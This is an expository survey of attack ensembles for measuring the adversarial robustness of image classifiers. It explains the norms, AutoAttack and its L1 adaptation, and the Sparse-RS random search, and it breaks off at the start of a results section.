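# Attack ensembles for sparse, patch and multi-norm adversarial perturbations

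## What does an attack ensemble measure, and what changes for sparse and patch attacks?

An image classifier gives an image one score per class and answers with the highest-scoring class. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer while a person would still see the same object. Researchers have proposed many defences, but most were broken soon after publication. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attributed much of this to poor testing, because a weak defence can look strong when it is tested only against weak attacks. One way to address this problem is to use an attack ensemble, which runs several different attacks on the same images so that the result does not depend on any single attack.

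Every such test needs a threat model, which specifies how an attacker may change an input and what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights and the defence, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. The allowed images usually form a norm ball, which contains every image within some distance ε of the original whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls match real threats poorly, but defend their use because the definition is exact and because a model that fails inside a norm ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

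### Four ways to measure a change

An image of two pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue channel, consists of six numbers. If an attacker adds 0.3 to the first pixel's red channel, subtracts 0.4 from its blue channel and changes nothing else, the perturbation is δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0, 0, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| L0, counted in features | number of changed entries | 2 |
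| L0, counted in pixels | number of pixels with any changed channel | 1 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.7 |
| L2 | Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 |

The choice of norm determines which changes to an image count as small. CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images, has 3,072 entries per image, and the usual limits on it are 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. Shifting every entry by 8/255 stays within the L-infinity limit, but the change has an L2 size of about 1.7 and an L1 size of about 96, far over the other two limits. Turning 20 black pixels white is a small L0 change, but it has an L1 size of 60 and an L-infinity size of 1, the largest possible. A good score under one of these limits is therefore weak evidence of a good score under the others.

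### Why the result is only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the worst change the threat model allows. Nobody can compute it for a large network. Finding the smallest harmful perturbation is NP-hard, as Croce and Hein (2019) note in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, and exact methods do not scale. So researchers run an attack, which searches for a harmful perturbation, and count the images that the classifier still gets right.

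A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also fail because its search missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and adding another attack can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

Few models are trained in a way that permits a mathematical proof of their minimum robust accuracy, so we usually can't tell how far an ensemble's figure is above the true one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one model that has such a proof, a classifier of handwritten digits whose designers had reported 96.38% robust accuracy. Their ensemble lowered this to 93.96%. The proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the ensemble's figure is at most 0.64 percentage points too high.

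### The four attacks in AutoAttack

That ensemble is AutoAttack, which consists of four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it, so the ensemble's robust accuracy is never higher than that of its strongest member. It is often lower, because different attacks succeed on different images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack the basis of the public leaderboard *RobustBench*, for L-infinity and L2. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, July 2026) still described the leaderboard's ranking as based on AutoAttack. Researchers outside the robustness field also use it. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies it to 1,024 validation images per model.

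**APGD with cross-entropy loss** is a version of projected gradient descent (PGD), the classic white-box attack, that adjusts its step size automatically. PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel, takes a step that raises the loss, and projects the result back into the norm ball. Its weakness is that the user must choose the step size, which strongly affects the outcome. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks progress at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. AutoAttack runs APGD for 100 iterations.

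**APGD with a targeted DLR loss.** Cross-entropy has a flaw of its own. When the classifier is extremely confident, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, although it changes none of the classifier's decisions. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes the effect:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)), with the maximum over all i ≠ y

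Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. A constant that multiplies every score cancels out. AutoAttack uses a variant with a slightly different denominator and targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. On one CIFAR-10 defence from 2019, 79.67% of the images were still classified correctly after APGD with cross-entropy, compared with 41.16% after the targeted DLR version.

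**Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, whereas APGD accepts any error inside the ball. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a plane. It projects the current point and the original image onto that plane, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, which keeps the search near the original. After crossing the boundary, it steps back towards the original and tries again. FAB needs no step size, and rescaling the model's scores does not affect it.

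The last member of AutoAttack, **Square Attack** (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses random search instead of gradients. It picks a square region at random, proposes a new perturbation there, and keeps it if the model's margin falls. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so a negative margin means an error. In the L-infinity version, the changed entries differ from the original by plus or minus ε wherever the pixel range permits. The squares shrink over the run, much as a gradient attack shortens its steps. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries.

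Croce and Hein's 2020 results show why a single attack is not enough. For each of the four attacks in their ensemble, AutoAttack, they measured the largest gap in robust accuracy on any model between that attack alone and the best-performing member. The gap was less than 12 percentage points for APGD with the targeted DLR loss, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models (those without random components), and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

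### Gradient masking

Several of those failures are caused by gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but following the model's gradients does not lead an attack to them. The model then looks more robust than it is.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Some contained operations with no usable derivative. Some added randomness, so a gradient computed on one pass was wrong for the next. Others chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks designed to get around these obstacles broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

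They also listed warning signs. One is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker has strictly more information, so the gradients are probably at fault. Another is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Ensembles include a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack because it can find adversarial examples that masked gradients hide. If it succeeds where the gradient-based attacks fail, the gradients are probably masked.

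A 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues classified 79.28% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. FAB broke none of them. The two APGD versions reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% even though it does not use gradients. All four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, so the gradient attacks broke some images that Square Attack had missed.

A fixed suite of attacks can also fail. Carlini and colleagues warned that people tune existing attacks against existing defences, so a new defence may defeat them by accident. They ask for an attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence, and RobustBench invites outsiders to submit such evaluations for the same reason.

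### What changes outside L-infinity and L2

The L-infinity ball suits gradient attacks very well because it and the pixel range both limit each entry separately, so an attacker can satisfy both by clipping each entry. The L2 ball limits the entries jointly, but its usual radius of 0.5 is small.

**L1.** At a radius of 12, every corner of the L1 ball lies outside the set of valid images, because a corner changes a single entry by 12 and an entry can change by at most 1. An attack that uses the full budget must therefore change at least 12 entries. Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that earlier L1 versions of PGD handled the intersection of the ball and the pixel range badly, and they rebuilt the components as L1-AutoAttack.

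The L0 ball is hard for PGD to search because it isn't convex, meaning that the straight line between two of its points can leave the ball. If an attacker may change one pixel, altering only pixel A is allowed, and so is altering only pixel B, but the average of the two images alters both and breaks the limit. PGD relies on small steps and a projection back into the ball. A small step can adjust the colour of a pixel already chosen, but swapping one pixel for another is a jump. There are about 5.5 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, even before choosing their colours. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) observed in *Sparse-RS* that PGD estimates robustness accurately for L-infinity and L2 but not for L0, and attributed this to the discrete structure of the L0 ball.

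An L1 limit is convex, but it is not a reliable stand-in for a sparsity limit, because perturbations within it need not be sparse (Zhong and Liu, 2024, *Sparse-PGD*).

**Patches.** An adversarial patch is a contiguous region that the attacker can place anywhere in the image and fill with any pixel values, like a sticker on a road sign. A 20 × 20 patch fits into a 224 × 224 image at 205 × 205 = 42,025 positions, far fewer than the number of pixel sets an L0 attack can choose from. At each position, the attacker chooses 1,200 numbers (three colour values for each of 400 pixels), and each can vary independently within the valid pixel range. But running a full gradient attack at every position would take 42,025 attacks per image. Patches belong to a wider family of structured sparse perturbations, where the changes must fall into a few groups of pixels such as rows, patches or frames. A frame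 around the image border has a fixed location, so the attacker chooses only its contents.

A union threat model lets the attacker pick the norm separately for each image, so a model must withstand the perturbations in every ball of the union on the same image. The union is generally not convex, even if each ball is.

### Two conventions that shift the numbers

Published results for sparse attacks often look comparable when they are not, partly because L0 can be counted in two ways. Pixel sparsity counts a pixel once, however many of its colour channels change, while feature sparsity counts each changed channel separately. On an RGB image, a budget of 24 pixels therefore permits up to 72 changed entries, but a budget of 24 features permits only 24.

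Counting pixels rather than features makes a large difference in practice. Croce and colleagues ran their random search on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist L1 attacks. The model misclassified 81.0% of the images when the search could change 24 pixels, but only 38.3% when it could change 24 features. Zhong and Liu count pixels, which they consider more meaningful, whereas the seven white-box L0-minimising attacks that Croce and colleagues collected all count features.

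Attacks also differ in their goal. A fixed-budget attack, such as APGD or Square Attack, searches for any perturbation of size at most ε that causes a misclassification. A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, searches for the smallest such perturbation and returns its size as a distance for each image. Robust accuracy at any ε is then the share of images whose distance exceeds ε. AutoAttack as a whole gives robust accuracy at only one ε per run, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten values of ε per model to draw an approximate curve.

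Both kinds of attack give only an upper bound on robustness. A minimum-norm attack finds a distance at least as large as the true minimum, so the resulting curve can overestimate the model's robustness but never underestimate it. Comparisons between the two kinds can also be unfair. Zhong and Liu note that some sparse attacks do not strictly enforce an L0 limit, and that their success drops sharply when their perturbations are cut to a fixed number of pixels. A low score at a fixed budget may therefore be due as much to this cut as to the attack itself.

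Little of AutoAttack can be reused directly for L0. The original versions of APGD and Square Attack handle L-infinity and L2 limits, and the original FAB also handles L1. None of these versions handles an L0 limit or a patch of unknown position. Scionis and colleagues found no AutoAttack baseline for L0 and no coverage of sparse robustness in the available benchmarks, although Zhong and Liu had already combined other attacks into an L0 ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack.

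This raises two questions. The first is whether APGD, FAB and Square Attack remain strong when adapted to a new set of allowed changes. The second is whether running diverse, parameter-free attacks in sequence still gives a trustworthy estimate of robustness when the attacks themselves are new.

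## How was AutoAttack adapted to L1 perturbations?

Under an L1 limit, an allowed image must lie in both the L1 ball and the box [0,1]^d, which contains every valid image with d entries. Earlier L1 versions of PGD mostly enforced the ball constraint first and the box constraint afterwards. In 2021, Croce and Hein identified this as a key reason these attacks were weak.

### SLIDE and EAD

PGD usually turns the gradient into a step by steepest ascent, which picks the step of a given size that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear. Under an L-infinity limit, that step moves every entry by the same amount. Under an L1 limit, it moves only the entry with the largest gradient, because each unit of budget raises the loss most there.

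Changing one entry per step is far too slow for an image with thousands of entries. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proposed a faster attack, SLIDE (sparse L1 descent). At each step, SLIDE selects the entries with the largest gradients, moves each by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result onto the L1 ball. By default, it selects the top 1% of entries on CIFAR-10, about 31 of 3,072.

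SLIDE partly accounts for the box by clipping its result to the valid range and skipping entries already at 0 or 1 when the gradient points outwards. In the same year, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, used an attack that stays inside the box throughout. They chose the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection, because they thought projecting onto the truncated ball would be complicated. Tramèr and Boneh found SLIDE stronger than this attack, so staying inside the box was not enough to make an attack strong.

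EAD, the elastic-net attack of 2018, is a minimum-norm attack. It minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that falls to zero once the model misclassifies the input. To find a good weight, it runs the whole optimisation nine times by default, which takes about nine times as much computation as a single run. Tramèr and Boneh judged SLIDE competitive with EAD while requiring less computation.

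### What clipping loses

For example, an attack might have an L1 budget of 1 on an image with two entries, x = (0.9, 0.5). A gradient step gives the change (0.8, 0.6), which has an L1 norm of 1.4.

Projecting onto the ball subtracts 0.2 from both changes and gives (0.6, 0.4). But the first entry can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.4). The exact projection onto the intersection gives (0.1, 0.5). The box caps the changes at 0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.6 and are within the budget, so the second change needs no further reduction.

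The loss is clearer with a third entry. Let x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and the proposed change be (0.8, 0.6, 0.5), with an L1 budget of 1. Ball projection followed by clipping gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.2), which uses only 0.6 of the budget. The exact projection gives (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), which uses all of it.

In general, let a_i be the size of the proposed change to entry i, and let r_i be the room that entry has in the proposed direction before it reaches 0 or 1. The exact projection keeps the direction of each change and sets its size to

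max{0, min(a_i − λ, r_i)}

with the same λ for every entry. If the capped changes min(a_i, r_i) already fit within the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise λ takes the value at which the new sizes add up to exactly ε. The older attacks chose λ first and applied the caps afterwards, so they threw away whatever budget the caps freed. Finding the exact λ requires sorting 2d numbers, which takes O(d log d) time, the same order as projecting onto the ball alone.

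Croce and Hein prove that the clipped point is never further from the original image in L1 distance than the exact projection, and is strictly closer under mild conditions. The clipped point is still a valid image, so the adversarial examples found by attacks that used it were genuine, but these attacks had trouble reaching the outer parts of the allowed set. In a simulation with random points, the problem was worst for steps that changed fewer than 50 entries, and SLIDE's steps change 31. Replacing the clipping with the exact projection made SLIDE slightly stronger with everything else unchanged.

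### The steepest step inside the box

The box also changes which step is steepest. The steepest step is now the change δ that maximises the sum of w_i δ_i, where w is the gradient, subject to the L1 budget and the pixel range. Each unit of budget used on entry i increases the sum by |w_i|, but the entry can change by at most r_i without leaving the pixel range. The steepest step therefore changes the entry with the largest |w_i| up to its limit, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out.

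With x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), a gradient of (5, 1, 3) and a budget of 1, the first entry increases by 0.1, the third by 0.8 and the second by the remaining 0.1. This raises the linear estimate of the loss by 0.5 + 2.4 + 0.1 = 3.0. A step computed without the box constraint puts the whole budget on the first entry and gains only 0.5 after clipping. Kang and colleagues had already used the same filling rule in their Frank-Wolfe attack.

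How many entries does such a step change? Suppose the pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The room in each entry is then uniform as well, with a mean of 0.5, so a budget of 12 should fill about 24 entries. For the exact figure, let k be the number of entries changed. The step needs more than m entries exactly when the first m rooms add up to less than ε, so

E[k] = P(0 < ε) + P(U_1 < ε) + P(U_1 + U_2 < ε) + …

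where the U_i are independent uniform variables and the sum has d terms. For ε = 12 the first 13 terms all equal 1, and the total is about 24.67. The excess over 24 arises because the last entry usually has more room than the remaining budget can fill. Croce and Hein also give a simple lower bound, (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, which is 18.5 here.

Real images are not uniform noise, so the best number of entries to move varies with the image and the gradient. The calculation still explains why moving many entries at once, which SLIDE did for speed, also makes sense geometrically, and it suggests that a fixed number such as 31 will often be wrong. Croce and Hein tested this by running SLIDE on 12 models with five settings between 0.1% and 10% of the entries. The default of 1% was best on eight models, 3% on three and 0.1% on one. A poor setting could make the attack much weaker. On one model, robust accuracy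 was 19.7% with the default and 64.4% with the 10% setting.

### L1-APGD step by step

L1-APGD starts with steps much denser than the steepest step and makes them sparser as it goes. The steepest step would change about 24 entries at a time, making slow progress on 3,072 entries when the attack has only 100 iterations.

1. **Sparse sign update.** The attack computes the gradient and selects the entries where it is largest. It takes the sign of each, scales the result to an L1 size of 1 and multiplies it by the step size. At the start it selects a fifth of all entries and uses a step size of ε. On CIFAR-10 that means 614 entries, each moving by about 5/255.
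2. **Exact projection.** It projects the new point onto the intersection of the ball and the box, and stores the point if its loss is the highest so far.
3. **Adaptive sparsity.** After every 4% of the iterations, it counts how many entries the best perturbation so far changes, and divides by 1.5. The result is the number of entries that the next steps will move. If the best perturbation changes 300 entries, for example, the next steps move 200.
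4. **Adaptive step size.** At the same checkpoints, it compares the new number with the previous one. If the new number is at least 95% of the old, the perturbation has almost stopped getting sparser, so the attack divides the step size by 1.5, though never below ε/10. Otherwise it resets the step size to ε and resumes from the best point.

L1-APGD shortens its steps based on the sparsity of the best perturbation, whereas the original APGD uses the progress of the loss. Croce and Hein found that L1-APGD's final steps changed about 2ε entries on average, close to the theoretical figure, although no rule requires a particular number.

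The version in the ensemble also shrinks the radius in stages. The points with the highest loss probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, which are hard to reach in few steps, but they lie in the interior of any larger ball, where the search can move more freely. The attack therefore spends the first 30% of its iterations at radius 3ε, the next 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε, and only this last phase produces valid adversarial examples. It stays within the box throughout and projects its result onto the next, smaller set between phases.

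On the two CIFAR-10 models for which Croce and Hein plotted progress over time, L1-APGD at a single radius beat the older PGD attacks in 25 iterations, even when those attacks ran for 100. Using the schedule of radii instead lowered robust accuracy further.

### The other members of the ensemble

L1-AutoAttack keeps AutoAttack's four-part structure and uses fixed settings. It runs L1-APGD five times with the cross-entropy loss and five times with the targeted DLR loss, at 100 iterations per run. FAB already had an L1 version, which Croce and Hein reused unchanged, with nine target classes.

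Square Attack needed a redesign because its existing versions build a perturbation on the surface of the norm ball and then clip it to the pixel range, which worked badly for L1. The new version is based on the L2 one but measures everything in the L1 norm. At each step, it picks two random square windows of the image. It sets the perturbation to zero in one window and uses the budget from both in the other, along with a share of any unused budget. It then multiplies the whole perturbation by 3 and applies the exact projection. Like the earlier versions, it keeps the result only if the model's margin falls.

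Multiplying by 3 makes the perturbation sparser. Suppose three entries have changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the budget is 1 and each entry can change by up to 1. These changes add up to exactly the budget, so projection leaves them as they are. Multiplied by 3, they become 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The exact projection then subtracts 0.7 from each and sets the negative result to 0, which gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The smallest change disappears and the largest grows from 0.5 to 0.8.

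Few black-box L1 attacks existed to compare with L1 Square Attack. Croce and Hein tested the Pointwise Attack, an L0 method that earlier L1 papers had used, and ZO-ADMM, a minimum-norm method that they had to adapt from its L2 code. With 5,000 queries, L1 Square Attack was stronger than both on all 12 models. On the most robust model, which classified 87.1% of clean images correctly, robust accuracy was 86.3% under ZO-ADMM, 79.7% under the Pointwise Attack and 71.8% under L1 Square Attack.

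### What the re-evaluation found

The 12 CIFAR-10 models in the main test included five trained for L-infinity robustness, three for L2, and three for several norms at once. The last three were two variants, AVG and MSD, by Maini and colleagues (2020) and one model by Madaan and colleagues (2021). Croce and Hein knew of no earlier work that had trained a model for L1 robustness alone, so they added their own, trained on adversarial examples from a ten-step L1-APGD.

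They compared L1-AutoAttack with five older attacks: SLIDE, EAD, the Pointwise Attack, ALMA and B&B. ALMA is a minimum-norm attack based on augmented Lagrangians, and B&B starts from an image the model misclassifies and works towards the original. SLIDE and B&B had ten restarts of 100 iterations each, ALMA had 1,000 iterations and EAD had 9,000. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at ε = 12 on 1,000 test images for eight of the models. "Older attacks combined" counts an image as broken if any of the five attacks succeeded.

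| Model | Clean | Originally reported | SLIDE | EAD | Older attacks combined | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 82.0 | 55.0 | 55.1 | 54.5 | 51.8 | 51.9 |
| Maini and colleagues, AVG | 84.6 | 54.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | 82.1 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 50.1 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| Kim and colleagues (2020), L-infinity | 81.9 | 81.2 | 19.9 | 24.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
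| Xu and Yang (2020), L-infinity | 83.8 | 59.6 | 13.9 | 18.1 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Augustin and colleagues (2020), L2 | 91.1 | – | 41.5 | 46.0 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| Xiao and colleagues (2020), L-infinity | 79.4 | – | 22.5 | 34.4 | 20.2 | 16.9 |
| Croce and Hein, L1 | 87.1 | – | 65.9 | 63.3 | 59.7 | 60.3 |

For the three multi-norm models, the original figures were 3 to 7 points too high. The gap was 52 points for Xu and Yang's model and 66 for Kim and colleagues' model. The 66-point gap is less certain because Kim and colleagues could not share their original models for privacy reasons. Croce and Hein instead retrained one with the published code, and their copy matched the original's robust accuracy but not its clean accuracy. Still, SLIDE and EAD also brought both models below 25%, so the original tests were very weak and most of the drop did not depend on the new attacks.

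The radii also caused confusion. Madaan and colleagues gave a radius of 2000/255, about 7.8, in their paper, but told Croce and Hein that the 55.0% figure was for a radius of 12.

L1-AutoAttack's advantage over individual older attacks varied widely. SLIDE overestimated robust accuracy by 10.5 points on the model by Augustin and colleagues, and EAD did so by almost 18 points on one of the L-infinity models. B&B came within 2.2 points of the ensemble on every model except the one by Xiao and colleagues, and did slightly better than the ensemble on the L1-trained model. However, B&B was much slower than L1-APGD. For 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, L1-APGD took 27 seconds and B&B took 149. On ImageNet, which has far larger images, they took 254 and 3,612 seconds.

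The older attacks combined had more than twice the ensemble's computing budget. They found lower robust accuracy on four of the 12 models, by at most 0.7 points, so L1-AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy on those four. Two of the four appear in the table, in the row for Xu and Yang and the last row. Croce and Hein suggest that their own L1 model slightly overfitted to L1-APGD, because that attack generated its training examples. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues revisited such comparisons with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks.

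Results on ImageNet were similar at ε = 60. Robust accuracy under the ensemble was 40.5% for an L2-trained model and 4.4% for an L-infinity-trained one, compared with 40.3% and 5.8% under the older attacks combined.

### Which members did the work

On 11 of the 12 models, adding FAB and Square Attack to the two L1-APGD attacks lowered robust accuracy at ε = 12 by at most 0.3 points. FAB, which Croce and Hein had reused without changes, was often much weaker than APGD, which they had rebuilt. On the AVG model, FAB left 59.5% robust accuracy, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss left 47.5%. However, FAB was also weaker on many models in the original L-infinity ensemble.

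The exception was Xiao and colleagues' defence, whose masked gradients had already hampered the L-infinity attacks. Each layer of this network keeps only its strongest activations and sets the rest to zero, which makes the loss jump as the input changes. FAB left 78.6% of the images correctly classified, almost the clean accuracy. The two versions of L1-APGD together left 27.2%, Square Attack alone 20.2% and the full ensemble 16.9%. Without Square Attack, the ensemble's black-box attack, the measured robustness would have been about ten points higher.

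SLIDE also did better than L1-APGD on this model, with 22.5%. The sparsest of the five sparsity settings, which changed only about three entries per step, worked best. L1-APGD's dense early steps may therefore be a disadvantage when the gradients are unreliable, but one model is weak evidence for that.

### L1 perturbations need not be sparse

An L1 limit also allows very dense perturbations. A budget of 12 spread evenly over the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image changes each entry by about 0.0039, or one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

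This matters for adversarial training with L1 attacks, where a model trains on examples that an attack generates as training proceeds and may learn to resist only the kind of perturbation that attack produces. Croce and Hein saw this happen when they trained a model with ten-step SLIDE. After about 4,000 training iterations, its accuracy under L1-APGD fell to nearly zero, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. They suspected that SLIDE's examples were too similar in sparsity, but left the question open. Letting SLIDE move 5% of the entries instead of 1% prevented the collapse, but the model reached only about 50% robust accuracy, roughly ten points less than one trained with L1-APGD.

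Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, traced the problem to these attacks moving only the entries with the largest gradients at each step, which strongly biases them towards sparse perturbations. A model can overfit to sparse perturbations and remain vulnerable to denser ones of the same L1 size. According to Zhong and Liu, L1-AutoAttack found non-sparse perturbations that fooled models where SLIDE had failed. One plausible reason is that L1-APGD begins by moving 614 entries at a time, about 20 times as many as SLIDE.

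As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues proposed a training method called Fast-EG-L1. It takes a single step along the full gradient, moving every entry in proportion to its gradient, and then projects the result onto an L1 ball with twice the test radius. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 12, the resulting model had 50.27% robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack after 0.67 hours of training. Training with the multi-step APGD gave 55.77% but took 2.58 hours. The other single-step methods in the comparison reached between 31.84% and 48.35%.

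## How does random search find the few pixels that fool a classifier?

A test of sparse robustness has to cap the number of changed pixels directly, because an L1 limit does not guarantee that a perturbation is sparse. Under such a cap, the attacker must choose which pixels to change and what colours to give them. Sparse-RS, the random search that Croce and colleagues published in 2022, chooses both by trial and error. It needs the model's class scores but no gradients. It also has versions for patches and frames, and sparse-AutoAttack uses it as its black-box attack.

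### The Pointwise Attack and CornerSearch

The Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses even less information, only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, for instance because of added salt-and-pepper noise, and greedily restores pixels to their original values as long as the image stays misclassified. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) reports that this works on small images but takes a prohibitive number of queries on large ones.

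CornerSearch, which Croce and Hein proposed in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), uses the classifier's scores. It first changes one pixel at a time, setting it to each corner of the colour cube, the eight colours whose red, green and blue values are all 0 or 1. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a survey of black-box attacks, it then ranks these one-pixel changes for each wrong class by how strongly they favour that class. Finally, it draws random combinations of k changes from these rankings and tests them. The tests don't depend on each other, so the attack can run them in large batches. In 2019 it outperformed the existing L0 attacks, including white-box ones.

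The first phase takes eight queries per pixel, or 8,192 for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. The attack makes all of these queries before it tries any combination of pixels. The ranking also scores each change on its own, although pixels may have a different effect when changed together.

### The algorithm

Sparse-RS skips the ranking and works on complete sets of k pixels from the start.

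1. Choose a set M of k pixels uniformly at random. Give each one a random corner of the colour cube, and call these colours Δ. All other pixels keep their original values.
2. At step i, choose α_i · k pixels from M at random (the set A) and equally many from outside M (the set B). The new set is M′ = (M \ A) ∪ B. The pixels in A return to their original colours, those in B receive random corner colours, and the rest of M stay as they are.
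3. Query the model on the new image and compute the margin, as Square Attack does.
4. If the margin is lower than the lowest so far, keep the new pixels and colours. Otherwise discard them and continue from the old set.
5. Stop when the margin turns negative or the query limit N runs out.

If the attacker wants one particular wrong class, the attack minimises the cross-entropy loss for that class instead of the margin.

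The fraction α_i shrinks over the run, as the squares in Square Attack do. It equals α_init / β, where β steps through 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 20. With a limit of N = 10,000 steps, β changes after 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps, and these points scale in proportion for other limits. The attack rounds α_i · k to the nearest whole number and always exchanges at least one pixel. With k = 150 and α_init = 0.3, it starts by exchanging 22 or 23 pixels per step and ends with two.

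To count features instead of pixels, the attack treats each colour channel as a separate grey pixel. The image then has three times as many "pixels", and the attack can change each one only to 0 or 1.

### One step with 20 pixels

Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 image of a ship uses k = 20 and is at a step where α_i = 0.3. If the current 20 changes give "ship" a score of 4.1 and the best wrong class, "truck", a score of 2.9, the margin is 1.2.

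The attack picks 0.3 × 20 = 6 of the changed pixels and restores their original colours. It then picks six of the 1,004 untouched pixels and gives each a random corner colour. The other 14 changed pixels stay as they are, so the image still has 20 changed pixels. If the scores are now 3.6 for "ship" and 2.8 for "truck", the margin has fallen to 0.8 and the attack keeps all six swaps. If the margin instead rises to 1.3, the attack discards all six, including any that would have helped on their own.

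This all-or-nothing rule is why the exchanges have to get smaller. Once 15 of the 20 pixels help the attack, any exchange of six must remove at least one of them. There are also about 1.4 × 10^25 ways to exchange six pixels here, counting the new colours, but only 20 × 1,004 × 8 = 160,640 ways to exchange one. Large exchanges are therefore useful early, when the search needs to move quickly away from a poor random start, and single exchanges are useful later for refining a good set.

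The published default, α_init = 0.3, exchanges fewer pixels at first than this example does. Because β starts at 2, the run begins at α_i = 0.15 and exchanges three of the 20 pixels. After 200 steps, it exchanges one at a time. Starting with six would require α_init = 0.6.

### Why a hard constraint is easy for random search

Random search only has to generate candidates that satisfy the L0 limit. Swapping equal numbers of changed and unchanged pixels keeps exactly k pixels changed at every step, so the search needs no projection and the non-convexity of the L0 ball is not an obstacle.

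Croce and colleagues used the same scheme to attack a malware detector whose input lists which of 545,333 features an Android app has. The attacker may add certain features but never remove any, so that the app keeps working. Sparse-RS therefore chooses only from the 233,727 permitted features and sets each chosen one to 1.

Sparse-RS also uses the full budget on every query, changing all k pixels and setting each to a colour at the limits of the colour range. An L0 limit restricts how many pixels change but not by how much, and Croce and colleagues expected larger perturbations to reach an error sooner. Using only these corner colours reduces a continuous choice of colour to eight options, but it means Sparse-RS cannot find an adversarial example that depends on an intermediate colour. Because it is a fixed-budget attack, it also does not look for the fewest pixels that suffice.

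### How many queries should it take?

Croce and colleagues analysed the search on a linear model with d binary features. Flipping a feature changes the margin by that feature's weight, so the best attack flips the k features with the lowest weights. A black-box attacker could estimate every weight with about d queries. But the attack may still succeed by flipping k of the m lowest-weight features, where m is larger than k.

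Suppose the search exchanges one feature at a time and already holds i features from the best m. To gain another, it must drop one of the k − i poor features and draw one of the m − i good ones that it lacks. The probability is

(k − i)/k × (m − i)/(d − k)

The expected wait is the inverse of this probability. Adding up the waits from i = 0 to i = k − 1 gives the expected total:

E[t] = (d − k) · k · Σ 1 / ((k − i)(m − i)) < (d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

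For an ImageNet image with d = 150,528 entries and k = 150, random search takes about 12,800 queries on average to find 150 entries among the best 10,000. If they must be among the best 1,000, it takes about 144,000, almost as many as estimating every weight would take. Random search therefore needs far fewer queries when many different sets of pixels would fool the classifier than when only a few would.

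Deep networks are not linear, but Croce and colleagues argue that the result holds approximately near the original image because most modern networks are piecewise linear. Sparse attacks make large changes to the pixels they touch, though, so the formula is more useful for explaining the method than for predicting how many queries it needs.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

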